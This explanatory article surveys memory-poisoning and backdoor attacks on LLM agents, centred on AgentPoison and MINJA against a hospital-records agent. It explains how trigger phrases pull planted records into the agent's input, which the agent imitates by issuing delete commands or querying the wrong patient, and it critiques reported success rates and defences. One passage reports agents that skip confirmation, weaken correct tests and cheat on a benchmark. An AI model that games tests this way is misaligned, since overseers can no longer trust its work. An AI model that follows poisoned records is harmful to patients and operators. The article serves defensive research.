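# Data poisoning of code-writing AI agents in healthcare and software, and the defences against it

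## What is a code-writing agent, and which of its data can be poisoned?

A code-writing agent is a language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots, that answers a request by generating code or database queries, which ordinary software then runs. Programmers use these agents to change software. Researchers have also built them for hospitals, to let doctors ask about patient records in plain English. The code an agent writes depends on data that other people supplied: the text the model learned from, the documents the agent looks up, and stored examples of earlier work. Data poisoning means planting false or hostile content in that data. The agent may then delete records, return the wrong patient's prescription or leak private information.

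### One request, step by step

*EHRAgent* (Shi, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent for electronic health records that later researchers have repeatedly used as a target for poisoning. Its tests use two research collections of de-identified intensive-care records. MIMIC-III covers 38,597 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston between 2001 and 2012. eICU covers more than 200,000 admissions across the United States in 2014 and 2015. The test questions reflect what over 200 hospital staff wanted to know, and answering a typical MIMIC-III question requires data from two or three of the database's tables.

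In one published example, the agent has to find how many times a certain patient had a pH test last month. It first has the model use descriptions of the tables to write a short note on where to look. For a lab test, the note should point to a dictionary table, which gives the test's code, and to the table of results, which lists each test under that code.

Software then searches the agent's long-term memory, a store of past questions and the programs that answered them, for the four questions most like the new one. The four matches for the pH question asked for counts of a prescription, a fluid, a forearm operation and a heart procedure. None concerned a lab test, but they still fit the task better than the agent's four original hand-written examples, which did not involve counting how often something happened.

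The table descriptions, the definitions of the available tools, the four past cases with their programs, the note and the question all go into a single input. The model replies with a Python program that can load tables, filter rows, calculate dates and run SQL, the standard language for database queries. Other software extracts the program and runs it without anyone reading it first. If the program crashes, the error message goes back to the model with a guess at the cause from a separate model call, and the model tries again, for up to ten rounds. A MIMIC-III question took about 53 seconds and cost 60 cents.

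Finally, the question and its program enter long-term memory if the answer was right. The researchers could check this because the benchmark comes with an answer key, which a hospital would not have. When Shi and colleagues stored every case that ran to completion, including those with wrong answers, the success rate on MIMIC-III fell from 58.97% to 53.24%. With no long-term memory, it was 51.73%, so most of the benefit of memory came from storing only correct cases. On the questions that needed the most tables, the success rate was 34.48% with unchecked memory and 42.74% with no long-term memory. These results used a June 2023 version of GPT-4, and a current model would presumably score higher.

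### Retrieval and imitation

Retrieval means selecting the stored records most similar to the current request and adding them to the model's input. The original EHRAgent measured similarity by edit distance, the number of single-character changes that turn one question into another. Later studies mostly use embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a separate model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. If q is the embedding of the new request and r that of a stored one, their cosine similarity is

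sim(q, r) = (q · r) / (‖q‖ ‖r‖)

The formula multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the lists' lengths as vectors. The similarity is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The agent retrieves the k stored records with the highest similarity.

Real embeddings contain hundreds of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the pH question has the embedding (0.8, 0.6) and the memory holds three records. All the embeddings have length 1, so dividing by their lengths changes nothing.

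| Stored question | Embedding | Similarity to the pH question |
|---|---|---|
| How many glucose tests did another patient have last month? | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.48 + 0.48 = 0.96 |
| How many patients had a pH test last year? | (1, 0) | 0.80 + 0 = 0.80 |
| Which drug cost the hospital most? | (−0.6, 0.8) | −0.48 + 0.48 = 0 |

With k = 2, the agent retrieves the first two records. The ranking does not depend on the stored programs or on who added them, so the record with the glucose question still ranks first even if its program counts the wrong patient's tests.

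A retrieved record serves as a demonstration in the model's input. It shows a past request with its solution, which the model imitates because language models generate text by continuing their input in a likely way. When the input shows four questions, each followed by a program, and then a fifth question, a likely continuation is a fifth program built like the other four. The examples do not change the model itself, so removing them from the input also removes their influence.

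In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested EHRAgent and two other agents and found that the closer a new request was to a stored one, the closer the agent's output was to the stored output, which they call experience-following. They then ran EHRAgent on 2,392 MIMIC-III questions, using a small model, GPT-4o-mini, and starting with 100 stored records. Accuracy was 16.89% when the memory was frozen. Storing every new case lowered it to 13.04%, while storing only the cases with correct answers raised it to 38.86%. The drop occurred without an attacker, because the agent copied its own mistakes and stored each copy as a further example.

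These results are less favourable to unchecked memory than those of the original EHRAgent tests, where it still beat having no memory overall. The baselines differ, so the comparison is loose, but a weaker model and a run four times as long would both give errors more chance to build up.

Stronger models still have this problem. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) compared six frontier models, including GPT-5.6 and several Claude models, with and without memory. After users asked the agents to skip confirmation on low-stakes coding chores, the agents also skipped confirmation and checking on simulated high-stakes tasks. Memories of legitimate repairs to outdated software tests led agents to weaken correct tests. The same memories also increased cheating on a coding benchmark, and among the Sonnet and Opus models, the increase was larger for the stronger ones.

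Deleting a bad record may not undo its influence either. In *More Memory, Worse Agents*, Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026) describe a loop in which a faulty stored rule shapes what the agent does, the log of that task enters memory, and the agent later infers the same faulty rule from the log. Their evidence that errors return this way is an association between older and newer rules in simulated household, shopping and science tasks.

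The researchers who attack EHRAgent have also altered its memory, which makes their results harder to compare. In *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction*, Dong, Xu and colleagues (2025) retrieve records by embedding and store every one, because users of a health-records agent often cannot tell whether its answer is right. Chen, Xiang and colleagues (2024), whose attack is called AgentPoison, added 700 successful cases to the memory. When it held only the original four cases, nearly every attack they tried worked well.

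### Where hostile content can enter

An attacker can plant poisoned data in four places: the model's training data, the agent's long-term memory, its short-term memory, and its knowledge base, if it has one. Long-term memory persists between sessions, while short-term memory holds the text of the current session only until that session ends. A knowledge base is a collection of documents or worked examples that the agent's operator has loaded.

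| Entry point | Access the attacker needs | How long the effect lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | A way to get text or code into a collection that a developer later trains on | As long as the trained model stays in use |
| Knowledge base | Write access to part of the collection, or to a public source that feeds it | Until someone removes the entry |
| Long-term memory | Write access to the store, an ordinary account where users share one memory, or control of outside content that the agent saves | Across sessions, until someone removes the record and whatever the agent derived from it |
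| Material read during a task | Control of a web page, email, file or tool output that the agent will read | One model call or one session, unless the agent saves the content |

Researchers studying attacks on long-term memory have assumed that the attacker has less and less access. Chen and colleagues assume an attacker who can write a few records into the memory store, which is plausible when an outside company hosts the store or when it draws on pages that anyone can edit. MINJA, an attack by Dong and colleagues, needs only an ordinary user's account, provided that all users share one memory. Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, assume an attacker who has no account and controls only a document or web page that the agent will read.

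In *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, Chu (2026) sorts 116 papers by the component under attack and by how long the attack lasts. Chu points out that a document an agent reads today can corrupt an unrelated session weeks later, with nothing unusual visible in either session. A filter that inspects one conversation at a time would have little evidence of such an attack.

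Three terms for these attacks overlap, and a single attack can fit all of them. *Data poisoning* means corrupting data that a model or agent will later learn from or consult. *Indirect prompt injection* means hiding an instruction in material the agent reads while working, which the agent then obeys as if it came from the user. A *backdoor* is planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger.

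A false statement in a reference document contains no instruction, so it is poisoning without injection. A web page that gets an agent to save a false note is an injection that leads to memory poisoning, which is data poisoning of long-term memory. Dash and colleagues stress that the attacker then needs only one successful write, whereas an ordinary injection has to be in the model's input each time it takes effect. AgentPoison uses poisoned records to plant a backdoor. Requests without the trigger get normal answers, so a routine accuracy check would probably miss the backdoor.

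Older backdoor attacks poison the training data, which puts the backdoor inside the model. Poisoned demonstrations act only when the agent retrieves them from its memory, without changing the model. Switching to an unaffected model therefore removes a backdoor that came from training data, but does not remove poisoned demonstrations from the agent's memory.

### What the damage looks like

Deletion is the most obvious harm, and it is the aim of Chen and colleagues' attack on EHRAgent. SQL can erase records as well as read them. The permissions of the agent's database account determine whether a deletion command succeeds. A hospital with good backups can restore the lost records once someone notices they are missing.

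A wrong answer may take longer to notice when the program runs without error. In the MINJA attack, a question about one patient returns another patient's data, and the result looks like any other prescription list. Even with no attacker involved, EHRAgent's programs ran but gave the wrong answer for more than a quarter of the questions on MIMIC-III. It generated a working program for 85.86% of the questions but the right answer for only 58.97%. Anyone who found such an error would therefore have little reason to suspect sabotage.

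Disclosure means that data reaches someone with no right to see it. An answer about the wrong patient can be a disclosure as well as an error, depending on who asked. Data can also leave the organisation. Chu gives the example of a malicious tool server that extracts sensitive data through instructions hidden in its tool descriptions. Even ordinary use carries some risk, because the agent may send records to an outside company's model. The terms of use for MIMIC-III and eICU forbid passing patient data to third parties, including online services, so Shi and colleagues opted out of the human review that Microsoft otherwise applies to its hosted models.

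### What "attack success rate" means

A memory attack has to get through several stages, and a study can measure success at any of them. Four rates cover the range:

- The *write success rate* is the share of attempts in which poisoned content ends up in memory.
- The *retrieval success rate* is the share of test requests for which the agent retrieves poisoned records.
- The *action success rate* is the share of test requests in which the agent produces the output or action the attacker wanted.
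- The *end-to-end success rate* is the share of test requests in which the whole chain ends in the intended effect on the environment, such as a row missing from the database.

An attack's reported success rate depends on both the stage measured and the denominator used. Suppose an attacker makes 100 attempts, 50 of them leave a poisoned record in memory, and 20 of those records later change what the agent does. A study could accurately report a success rate of 50% (records stored per attempt), 40% (records that changed the agent's behaviour per record stored) or 20% (records that changed its behaviour per attempt).

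AgentPoison, MINJA and MPBench (a benchmark by Dash and colleagues) each use their own set of labels, and the sets do not correspond to one another.

| Study and label | What it counts | Equivalent here |
|---|---|---|
| AgentPoison, ASR-r | Test requests for which *all* the retrieved records are poisoned | Retrieval success rate, strictly defined |
| AgentPoison, ASR-a | Test requests that produce the target action, among those where retrieval succeeded | Action success rate, given retrieval |
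| AgentPoison, ASR-t | Test requests that end in the intended effect on the environment | End-to-end success rate |
| MINJA, ISR | The attacker's own queries that yield the intended malicious record | Write success rate |
| MINJA, ASR | Test requests about the victim whose responses contain the attacker's reasoning | Action success rate |
| MPBench, ASR | Test cases in which the attacker's instruction, or a paraphrase, ends up in memory | Write success rate |
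| MPBench, RSR | Successful writes after which a response in a later session follows the instruction | Action success rate, given a write |

"ASR" therefore means a completed write in MPBench and changed reasoning in MINJA. MPBench's RSR is probably the most misleading label. It stands for "retrieval success rate" but measures behaviour, and it excludes every case in which the write failed. *MemSecBench* (2026) avoids the confusion by separately reporting successful writes, exploitation given a successful write, and end-to-end success over all cases.

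How often an agent retrieves poisoned content is a poor measure of harm. In *MemoryDojo* (2026), where RSR does mean retrieval, a memory system called Letta paired with one model retrieved the poisoned content every time, but later behaviour met the attacker's goal in only 15.09% of cases. Paired with GPT-5.6-Luna, Letta retrieved the content only 72.21% of the time, but later behaviour met the attacker's goal in 46.26% of cases, about three times as often.

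## Can a poisoned record make a health-records agent delete patient data?

In July 2024, Chen and colleagues released AgentPoison, a memory-poisoning attack, and tested whether it could make EHRAgent delete data. They planted two records in the agent's long-term memory. When a user's question contained a certain phrase, the agent produced a deletion command more than half the time. The experiment did not show that any data was deleted, and it gave the attacker a good deal of access.

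Chen and colleagues attacked two other agents, but aimed for deletion only with EHRAgent. They tried to make an agent that plans a car's movements stop the car suddenly, and to make an agent that answers general-knowledge questions give a wrong or useless answer.

### What the attacker needs

The attacker must be able to add a few records to the agent's memory. Chen and colleagues give the example of Wikipedia, which anyone can edit. This example applies to their question-answering agent, which searches 10,000 Wikipedia passages, but not to EHRAgent, whose memory holds only past questions and programs. In a hospital, the attacker would more plausibly be an insider or someone who had broken into the memory store.

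*When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) dismisses attacks of this kind as impractical because the attacker needs either direct access to the memory or a user's credentials. This objection is weaker where the memory is less protected than the database. An employee who is allowed to edit the agent's stored examples but not the patient records could use those examples to change the records through the agent. Some memory poisoning also doesn't require write access; *A Survey on Agentic Security* (2025) notes that MINJA works through ordinary queries.

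AgentPoison also assumes that the attacker has a copy of the agent's embedding model. Hiding which model the agent uses would be weak protection, because triggers prepared on one embedding model generally worked on others, including an OpenAI model that outsiders can use only through its online interface.

The last condition is probably the hardest to meet in a hospital. The user's request has to contain the trigger, which in the EHRAgent test was a short string of words unrelated to medicine that a doctor would have no reason to type. Gowda (2026) points out in *MEMSAD* that the attacker therefore needs some control over how requests reach the agent, for instance through the software that users type into.

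An attacker with that much control could ask the agent directly to delete the data. The trigger conceals the attack, because the request still looks much like an ordinary question.

In a retest outside healthcare, Gowda found that the agent retrieved at least one poisoned record for 25% of requests without the trigger and 100% of requests with it. Gowda treats the higher figure as the correct one because Chen and colleagues specified that requests contain the trigger. The lower figure also matters to defenders because it is closer to what an attacker achieves by poisoning the memory alone.

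### Why the agent retrieves and copies the planted records

Each planted record is an ordinary question with the trigger added, followed by a harmful solution. A well-chosen trigger shifts the embeddings of all questions that contain it to roughly the same place, far from those of normal questions, so a new request with the trigger ends up next to the planted records.

In the two-number example from the previous section, the pH question had the embedding (0.8, 0.6). Suppose that adding the trigger changes this embedding to (0.8, −0.6), and that the memory now also holds a planted record at (0.6, −0.8).

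| Stored record | Embedding | Similarity to the pH question | Similarity once the question contains the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glucose tests last month | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.96 | 0 |
| Patients with a pH test last year | (1, 0) | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Most expensive drug | (−0.6, 0.8) | 0 | −0.96 |
| Planted record | (0.6, −0.8) | 0 | 0.96 |

An agent that retrieves two records would rank the planted one first when the question contains the trigger and pass over it otherwise, so the poisoned agent can still answer other questions correctly.

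Once retrieved, the planted record works like any other demonstration. The model's input contains a question with an odd phrase, followed by a deletion, and then a new question with the same phrase, so the model is likely to produce another deletion. Xiong and colleagues also found this imitation of stored examples, called experience-following, in agents built on newer models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

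The records planted in EHRAgent's memory paired a question with a solution that did something quite different. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that inspection can easily expose such records, but this helps only if someone reads the memory.

### The test on EHRAgent

Chen and colleagues used the enlarged memory of about 700 records because even weak attacks succeeded against EHRAgent's original memory of four records. A newly installed agent with a nearly empty memory would presumably be easier to attack than the one in the published results.

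They then planted the two poisoned records and drew 100 test questions. The attack was meant to make the agent state in its reasoning that it would delete a patient's data and issue a deletion command in its code. The action success rate measures how often the agent made the statement, and the end-to-end success rate measures how often it issued the command.

The researchers tried two language models, GPT-3.5 and the 70-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 3, each with two published embedding models, DPR and REALM.

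| Language model | Embedding model | Retrieval | Action, given retrieval | End-to-end | Accuracy on normal questions (without poisoning) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | DPR | 98.9% | 97.9% | 58.3% | 72.9% (73.0%) |
| GPT-3.5 | REALM | 97.9% | 91.7% | 53.7% | 74.8% (71.6%) |
| LLaMA 3 | DPR | 100.0% | 21.5% | 65.6% | 41.0% (37.7%) |
| LLaMA 3 | REALM | 96.7% | 7.7% | 68.9% | 34.4% (32.8%) |

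LLaMA 3 has a far lower action rate than GPT-3.5, but the end-to-end rate does not show that it is far more resistant. If the agent had to state the deletion before it could issue the command, the end-to-end rate could not exceed the retrieval rate times the action rate, which is how Gowda calculates it. For LLaMA 3 with DPR, that product is 21.5%, but the reported end-to-end rate is 65.6%.

Most likely, LLaMA 3 often copied the deletion command without the statement announcing it. If so, at least two-thirds of its deletion commands came unannounced. GPT-3.5, by contrast, announced a deletion in about 97% of cases but issued the command in only 58.3%. A monitor that searched the agent's reasoning for stated plans to delete would have raised many false alarms with GPT-3.5 and missed most of LLaMA 3's commands.

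The retrieval figures are supposed to include only retrievals in which every record is poisoned, but the original EHRAgent retrieves four records and only two were planted. Either the tested version retrieved no more than two, or the figures include retrievals that contained clean records. An agent that retrieves four records would see at least two clean examples, which might weaken the attack.

The sample was also small. The researchers drew 100 questions but may have scored fewer. Almost none of the end-to-end rates and accuracies are whole percentages, as they would be with 100 questions, and all the LLaMA 3 figures in those two columns match fractions with a denominator of 61. With 61 to 100 questions, a rate near 60% has a margin of error of 10 to 12 percentage points either way, so the difference between GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3 in the end-to-end column could easily be chance.

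The same goes for the claim that poisoning leaves normal performance intact. GPT-3.5's accuracy with DPR fell from 73.0% to 72.9%, while accuracy in the other three set-ups rose by as much as 3.3 points. Two poisoned records are unlikely to have improved the agent, so changes of a few points are probably noise. The test could rule out a large drop in accuracy but not a modest one.

### Was any data deleted?

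The published results do not show that patient data was deleted. Chen and colleagues give a collision as an example of end-to-end success, but they measured more modest outcomes. For the driving agent, they measured how far the planned path strayed from the correct one. For EHRAgent, the outcome they specify is a SQL deletion command.

The command, as named in the paper, is not a standard SQL statement, and an ordinary database would reject it as an error. It may be shorthand for a real command, or a harmless stand-in that made successes easy to count. In either case, 58.3% is the share of triggered requests for which the agent produced the command, not the share in which a patient's record was deleted.

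For a real deletion, the command would have to be valid, the surrounding software would have to run it, and the database would have to allow it. EHRAgent's software runs programs without review, so it would not have stopped the command, but database permissions could have. The agent only needs to read records, and if a hospital gave it a read-only account, even a valid deletion command would fail.

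### The headline figures

The AgentPoison abstract gives an average attack success rate above 80% "on each agent", with a poisoning rate below 0.1%. The results are less uniform when averaged over the four set-ups for each agent.

| Agent | Planted records | Records in memory | Share poisoned | Average retrieval | Average end-to-end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 20 | 23,000 | 0.09% | 81.2% | 57.5% |
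| Question answering | 4 | 10,000 | 0.04% | 63.8% | 68.5% |
| EHRAgent | 2 | about 700 | 0.3% | 98.4% | 61.6% |

The "over 80%" figure is a retrieval rate. Across all three agents, Chen and colleagues report average retrieval of about 81% and average end-to-end success of about 63%. The question-answering agent's retrieval rate averaged only 63.8%, so the "over 80%" figure does not hold for every agent.

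The poisoning rate is correct for the two agents with large memories but about three times too low for EHRAgent. The error hardly matters in practice, since two records are very few, and in a separate test a single planted record was enough for an average retrieval rate of 62%. But the figure has spread to *A Survey on Agentic Security*, which correctly separates the retrieval rate from the end-to-end rate yet still repeats "under 0.1%" for the attack as a whole.

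### The two defences they tried

Chen and colleagues tested two defences that act on the user's request before retrieval. The first, a perplexity filter, uses a language model to measure how improbable the request is and rejects it if the score is above a threshold. This should catch strings of unrelated words. The second, rephrasing, has a model reword the whole request, which may remove or alter the trigger.

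The table gives end-to-end success rates. The first row comes from the main GPT-3.5 runs, whose set-up the defence tests appear to share.

| Defence | Driving | Question answering | EHRAgent |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 58.6% | 58.3% |
| Perplexity filter | 47.2% | 61.2% | 59.6% |
| Rephrasing | 50.0% | 62.0% | 17.0% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the attack withstands both defences, but the main text of the paper covers only the defence tests on the driving and question-answering agents. The EHRAgent results, in an appendix, suggest that rephrasing does weaken the attack. Rephrasing the request cut the retrieval rate to 34.0% and the end-to-end rate to 17.0%, a fall of about 70%. Accuracy on normal questions was 75.1%, so rephrasing did no visible harm to the agent's ordinary work.

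It is unclear why rewriting the whole question worked so much better on EHRAgent than on the driving and trivia agents. When the researchers reworded only the trigger and kept its meaning, the attack's end-to-end success rate was still 50.0%. A model that rewrites a whole clinical question may drop the odd phrase because it doesn't fit. This would be less likely in a driving prompt or a trivia question, where the triggers were longer and less out of place.

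A 17% chance of a deletion command is still far too high for a hospital to accept. The result also comes from one small test, against an attacker who had not prepared for the defence. Still, it contradicts the general claim that rephrasing fails, and it does so for the only medical agent in the study.

The perplexity filter did not protect EHRAgent, and accuracy with it was slightly lower, at 70.2%. In *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark that covers ten models, perplexity-style filters could also reduce performance on harmless tasks, and were less reliable than defences that judge or clean a record before storing it. Other defences try to stop the action that results if the model is deceived. *Progent* (2025), for example, checks each tool call against a policy.

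### Do newer models resist it?

GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 3 are old models, so their results are not a reliable measure of what a current agent would do. More recently, Gowda tested a tool-using agent built on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. When the agent retrieved a poisoned record, it carried out the attacker's action 48% of the time.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Fixating on Prompts*, reran AgentPoison on EHRAgent with several newer models. They used 580 questions from each of two intensive-care collections, MIMIC-III and eICU, a much larger sample than the original. At least five human experts read the log of each run and decided whether the attack had succeeded.

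| Model | MIMIC-III: retrieval | MIMIC-III: success | eICU: retrieval | eICU: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 58.8% | 49.5% | 84.1% | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o | 63.3% | 51.0% | 87.8% | 82.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 70.5% | 65.5% | 87.8% | 80.3% |
| GPT-5 | 62.4% | 54.1% | 86.2% | 77.4% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 45.3% | 41.6% | 80.9% | 75.7% |

GPT-5 was about as vulnerable as GPT-3.5. Gemini 3.0 Pro has the lowest attack success rates in the table, but most of its advantage on MIMIC-III comes from retrieving the poisoned record less often. Assuming every successful attack began with that retrieval, Gemini followed the poisoned record about 92% of the time after retrieving it, compared with 87% for GPT-5 and 84% for GPT-3.5. On this evidence, several years of progress in language models did not make them less likely to follow poisoned examples in their own stored records.

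Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile with the original study. Retrieval should depend mostly on the embedding model, yet on MIMIC-III it varied by 25 points between language models, and with GPT-3.5 it was 40 points below the figure that Chen and colleagues reported. The agents' memories may have differed, for example if each agent kept adding its own cases during the run. Mao and colleagues also had little reason to get the best results from AgentPoison, because they were promoting a rival attack of their own.

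The attack was also less stealthy in the rerun. GPT-5's success rate on normal MIMIC-III questions fell from 56.6% to 52.1%. On TREQS, a third set of medical questions, Gemini's fell from 71.8% to 62.0%. A hospital that tracked its agent's accuracy might notice a drop of that size, but it would first need a way to tell which answers were right.

Newer models have replaced both GPT-5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro. Mao and colleagues also describe the attacker's goal only as an "intended" change in the agent's actions and do not specify deletion. Their results are good evidence that models from 2025 still imitate planted records, but it is less certain that those models would do something as drastic as erasing a patient's data when asked about a lab test.

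## Can an ordinary user corrupt a memory that other users share?

In MINJA, an attack designed by Dong and colleagues, the attacker is an ordinary user who asks the agent questions and reads its answers, and the agent itself saves the false records. Unlike AgentPoison, MINJA requires no write access to the agent's memory and no control over the victim's request. On EHRAgent, it misdirected the agent's reasoning on more than half of later questions about a chosen patient. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) found the attack much weaker when the memory already held genuine questions about the same patient.

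### How a question becomes a false record

EHRAgent saves each case as a question, the agent's written reasoning and the program it produced. Users cannot edit these records, but their questions determine what the records contain. In MINJA, the attacker's questions include a false claim about the data. If the agent accepts the claim, it repeats the claim in its reasoning and writes a program to match, and the software stores the result as a past case. Some of the records left after the attack contain ordinary questions, and the false claim appears only in the agent's reasoning.

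When another user asks about the same patient, the agent retrieves these records and imitates them. The attack needs no odd trigger phrase, because the user already has to type the patient's number or the drug's name, and that brings up the false records.

The attack tried to make the agent give a wrong answer, not delete anything. The agent was meant to be tricked into looking up the wrong patient in the MIMIC-III tests and the wrong drug in the eICU tests. In one published example, the agent is asked how many days have passed since a patient last received phenylephrine, which raises blood pressure, but its program searches for metoprolol, which lowers it. The answer would be an ordinary-looking number of days, and a doctor would probably have to read the program to notice the mistake.

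A read-only database account could stop a deletion command, but it would not help here because the misdirected program only reads data, which the agent has permission to do.

The attack depends on users sharing one memory. Dong and colleagues argue that shared memory is common because agents need many past cases to learn from. Sunil and colleagues expect hospital staff to benefit from one another's questions, which is plausible. Dong and colleagues' example of ChatGPT is weaker, because the setting they cite lets OpenAI train models on users' conversations, which is different from letting one user's chatbot search another user's memories.

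Separating users' memories should block the attack in its basic form. *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (2026) describes experiments with synthetic users in which a pooled memory disclosed one user's entries to another. Splitting the store, filtering records by owner, and checking ownership after retrieval each prevented this. Those experiments concerned leaks, but the same measures would keep an attacker's records out of other users' requests. As Dong and colleagues reply, an attacker could still hijack an account, but this takes more than an ordinary user's access, and the damage would be confined to that account's memory.

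### The results on EHRAgent

Dong and colleagues tested nine pairs of patients on MIMIC-III and nine pairs of drugs on eICU, with GPT-4 as the agent's model. The memory started with four genuine cases. For each pair, they mixed 15 attack questions in random order with 50 genuine questions from other users, none of which mentioned the victim patient or drug. They then asked 30 new questions about the victim.

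| Collection | What the attacker swaps | Write success | Action success | Action success across the nine pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIMIC-III | Patient | 95.6% | 57.0% | 43.3% to 76.7% |
| eICU | Drug | 98.5% | 90.0% | 86.7% to 96.7% |

The paper's headline averages, 98.2% for write success and 76.8% for action success, also include a shopping agent and an agent that answers multiple-choice questions.

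These action success rates measure how often responses contain the attacker's reasoning, not how often users would have received the wrong patient's data. Some of the misdirected programs may have crashed or failed in other ways.

On questions that did not concern the victim, average accuracy fell by 0.7 points on MIMIC-III and did not change on eICU. Results for individual pairs ranged from a fall of 13.3 points to a rise of 10, but each pair was tested on only 30 questions, so one answer changed the result by 3.3 points. The averages are more reliable because they cover 270 questions per collection. A hospital that monitored only its agent's overall accuracy would probably not notice the attack.

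The set-up helped the attacker because EHRAgent stored every record without user review, although Shi and colleagues had designed its memory to hold only successful cases. Asking users to approve their own cases might not have changed much. The shopping agent stored only cases it had handled correctly, on the reasoning that a shopper can easily tell whether a case was, and write success was still 96.3% with GPT-4 and 99.3% with GPT-4o. The person who asks the question also gives the feedback, so an attacker can approve a false record. Review by someone else would be a stronger test.

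The attacker's other advantage was the number of attack records. The attacker made five submissions per attack question on MIMIC-III and six on eICU. If EHRAgent stored all of them, as its settings imply, the attacker added 75 and 90 records respectively to a memory with 54 genuine ones. Limiting how many records one user can add would make this harder, though Dong and colleagues note that several attackers could work together.

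### What genuine records change

Dong and colleagues also varied the number of genuine questions while keeping the number of attack questions at 15. They used three of the nine pairs from each collection.

| Genuine questions | MIMIC-III: write | MIMIC-III: action | eICU: write | eICU: action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 100.0% | 68.9% | 95.6% | 95.6% |
| 50 | 100.0% | 61.1% | 95.6% | 87.8% |
| 75 | 93.3% | 44.4% | 91.1% | 82.2% |
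| 100 | 82.2% | 31.1% | 93.3% | 88.9% |

Action success fell by more than half on MIMIC-III but changed little on eICU. Dong and colleagues suggest that MIMIC-III questions are short and similar across patients, so genuine questions about other patients can displace the poisoned ones from the four places in the agent's input. A drug's name probably distinguishes a question more than a patient's number does, which would explain why the eICU attack held up better.

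None of these genuine questions concerned the victim. Sunil and colleagues tested a memory that started with six genuine cases, two about the victim patient and four on general health questions. They used two smaller models and gave the attacker two or four attempts, far fewer than in the original study.

| Memory before the attack | Attack questions | Records retrieved | Action success, GPT-4o-mini | Action success, Llama 3.1 8B |
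|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2 | 3 | 62% | 52.94% |
| Six genuine cases | 2 | 3 | 6.67% | 0% |
| Six genuine cases | 4 | 3 | 6% | 0% |
| Six genuine cases | 4 | 5 | 20% | 13.33% |
| Six genuine cases | 4 | 10 | 38% | 27.27% |

When the memory held no genuine cases, the agent had only poisoned examples to imitate. Once it held six, the attack almost stopped working. Doubling the number of attack questions did not make the attack effective again, but retrieving more records did, because poisoned records that had ranked too low to be retrieved now reached the model.

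Genuine cases may also protect the agent by giving the model a correct example to follow even when a poisoned one is present. Sunil and colleagues report that the "injection success rate" for GPT-4o-mini rose from 26% to 100% as the agent retrieved more records. The number of records retrieved for a later question should not affect whether an earlier one entered memory, so this rate must partly measure retrieval. If so, poisoned records reached GPT-4o-mini in every test with ten retrieved records, yet the attack succeeded in only 38%, compared with 62% when there were no genuine cases. For Llama, the rate stayed above 93% even when no attack succeeded.

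The fall is striking, but the study gives only weak grounds for reassurance. Its code comes from a university course project. All the attack tests used one pair of patients and one question, about the length of a stay in intensive care, with 50 wordings of the false claim. Some of the reported percentages are impossible with 50 tests. The 6.67% would fit 15, 30 or 45 tests, and an injection rate of 99.95% would need about 2,000. Sunil and colleagues name MIMIC-III as their source of data, but the patient numbers are in the format used in eICU. A fall from 62% to 7% is very unlikely to be due to chance, even with 15 tests, but the result might apply only to these patients or this question.

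The attack also differed from the original in that the poisoned questions in the published examples still contained the false claim, whereas MINJA ends with questions that look ordinary. Sunil and colleagues kept EHRAgent's retrieval by edit distance, which would rank a question with a long claim attached below a plain question about the same patient. Dong and colleagues used embeddings, and the attack worked about equally well with all six embedding models they tried.

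The result for ten records is also hard to apply to a working system. If the researchers cleared the memory between tests, it held only six genuine cases and four attack questions, so the agent was reading all of it. In a larger memory, the ten closest records might all be genuine, or all poisoned.

Sunil and colleagues infer that the attack would be very difficult in a real hospital, whose systems hold millions of records. But the agent's memory holds past questions, which are much scarcer than patient records. The two genuine questions about the targeted patient probably protected the agent in their experiment, since the other four cases had little to do with that patient. Even in a large hospital, a newly admitted patient would have no such questions on file.

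### Newer models

GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.1 8B are both old and small. Liu, Liang and colleagues (*Forgetting is Not Always Bad*, 2026) reran MINJA on EHRAgent with newer small models while testing their own defence. The table shows action success without any defence, next to the original GPT-4 results.

| Model | MIMIC-III | eICU |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (original study) | 57.0% | 90.0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 63.37% | 90.71% |
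| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 66.67% | 62.50% |

GPT-5.4-mini was no more resistant than GPT-4. Claude Haiku 4.5 was more resistant on eICU, but its 62.50% attack success rate may come from only 24 tests, because 15 successes in 24 would give that rate and the reported accuracy also fits a sample of 24. Liu and colleagues count successes cumulatively over the whole attack, so small differences from the original study mean little.

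How an agent stores its memories may matter more than which model it uses. *MemPoison* tested ten agents that performed 91% to 97% of tasks correctly with clean memories. Poisoned memories changed their answers to the attacker's target in 55% to 67% of cases. Memories that kept each record intact were the most vulnerable. Summarising records into notes weakened the attack somewhat, and splitting them into separate facts weakened it more. EHRAgent keeps records intact because it needs whole programs to imitate, so it would have to change how it learns to adopt either alternative.

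### Screening questions before the agent answers

Because the false claim is easiest to see while it is still in the attacker's question, Dong and colleagues had GPT-4o screen questions before they reached the agent. Given a description of this particular attack, GPT-4o flagged 131 of 135 attack questions on MIMIC-III and 130 of 135 on eICU. With the same description, it flagged none of the attack questions sent to the shopping and multiple-choice agents, where the false claims took a different form.

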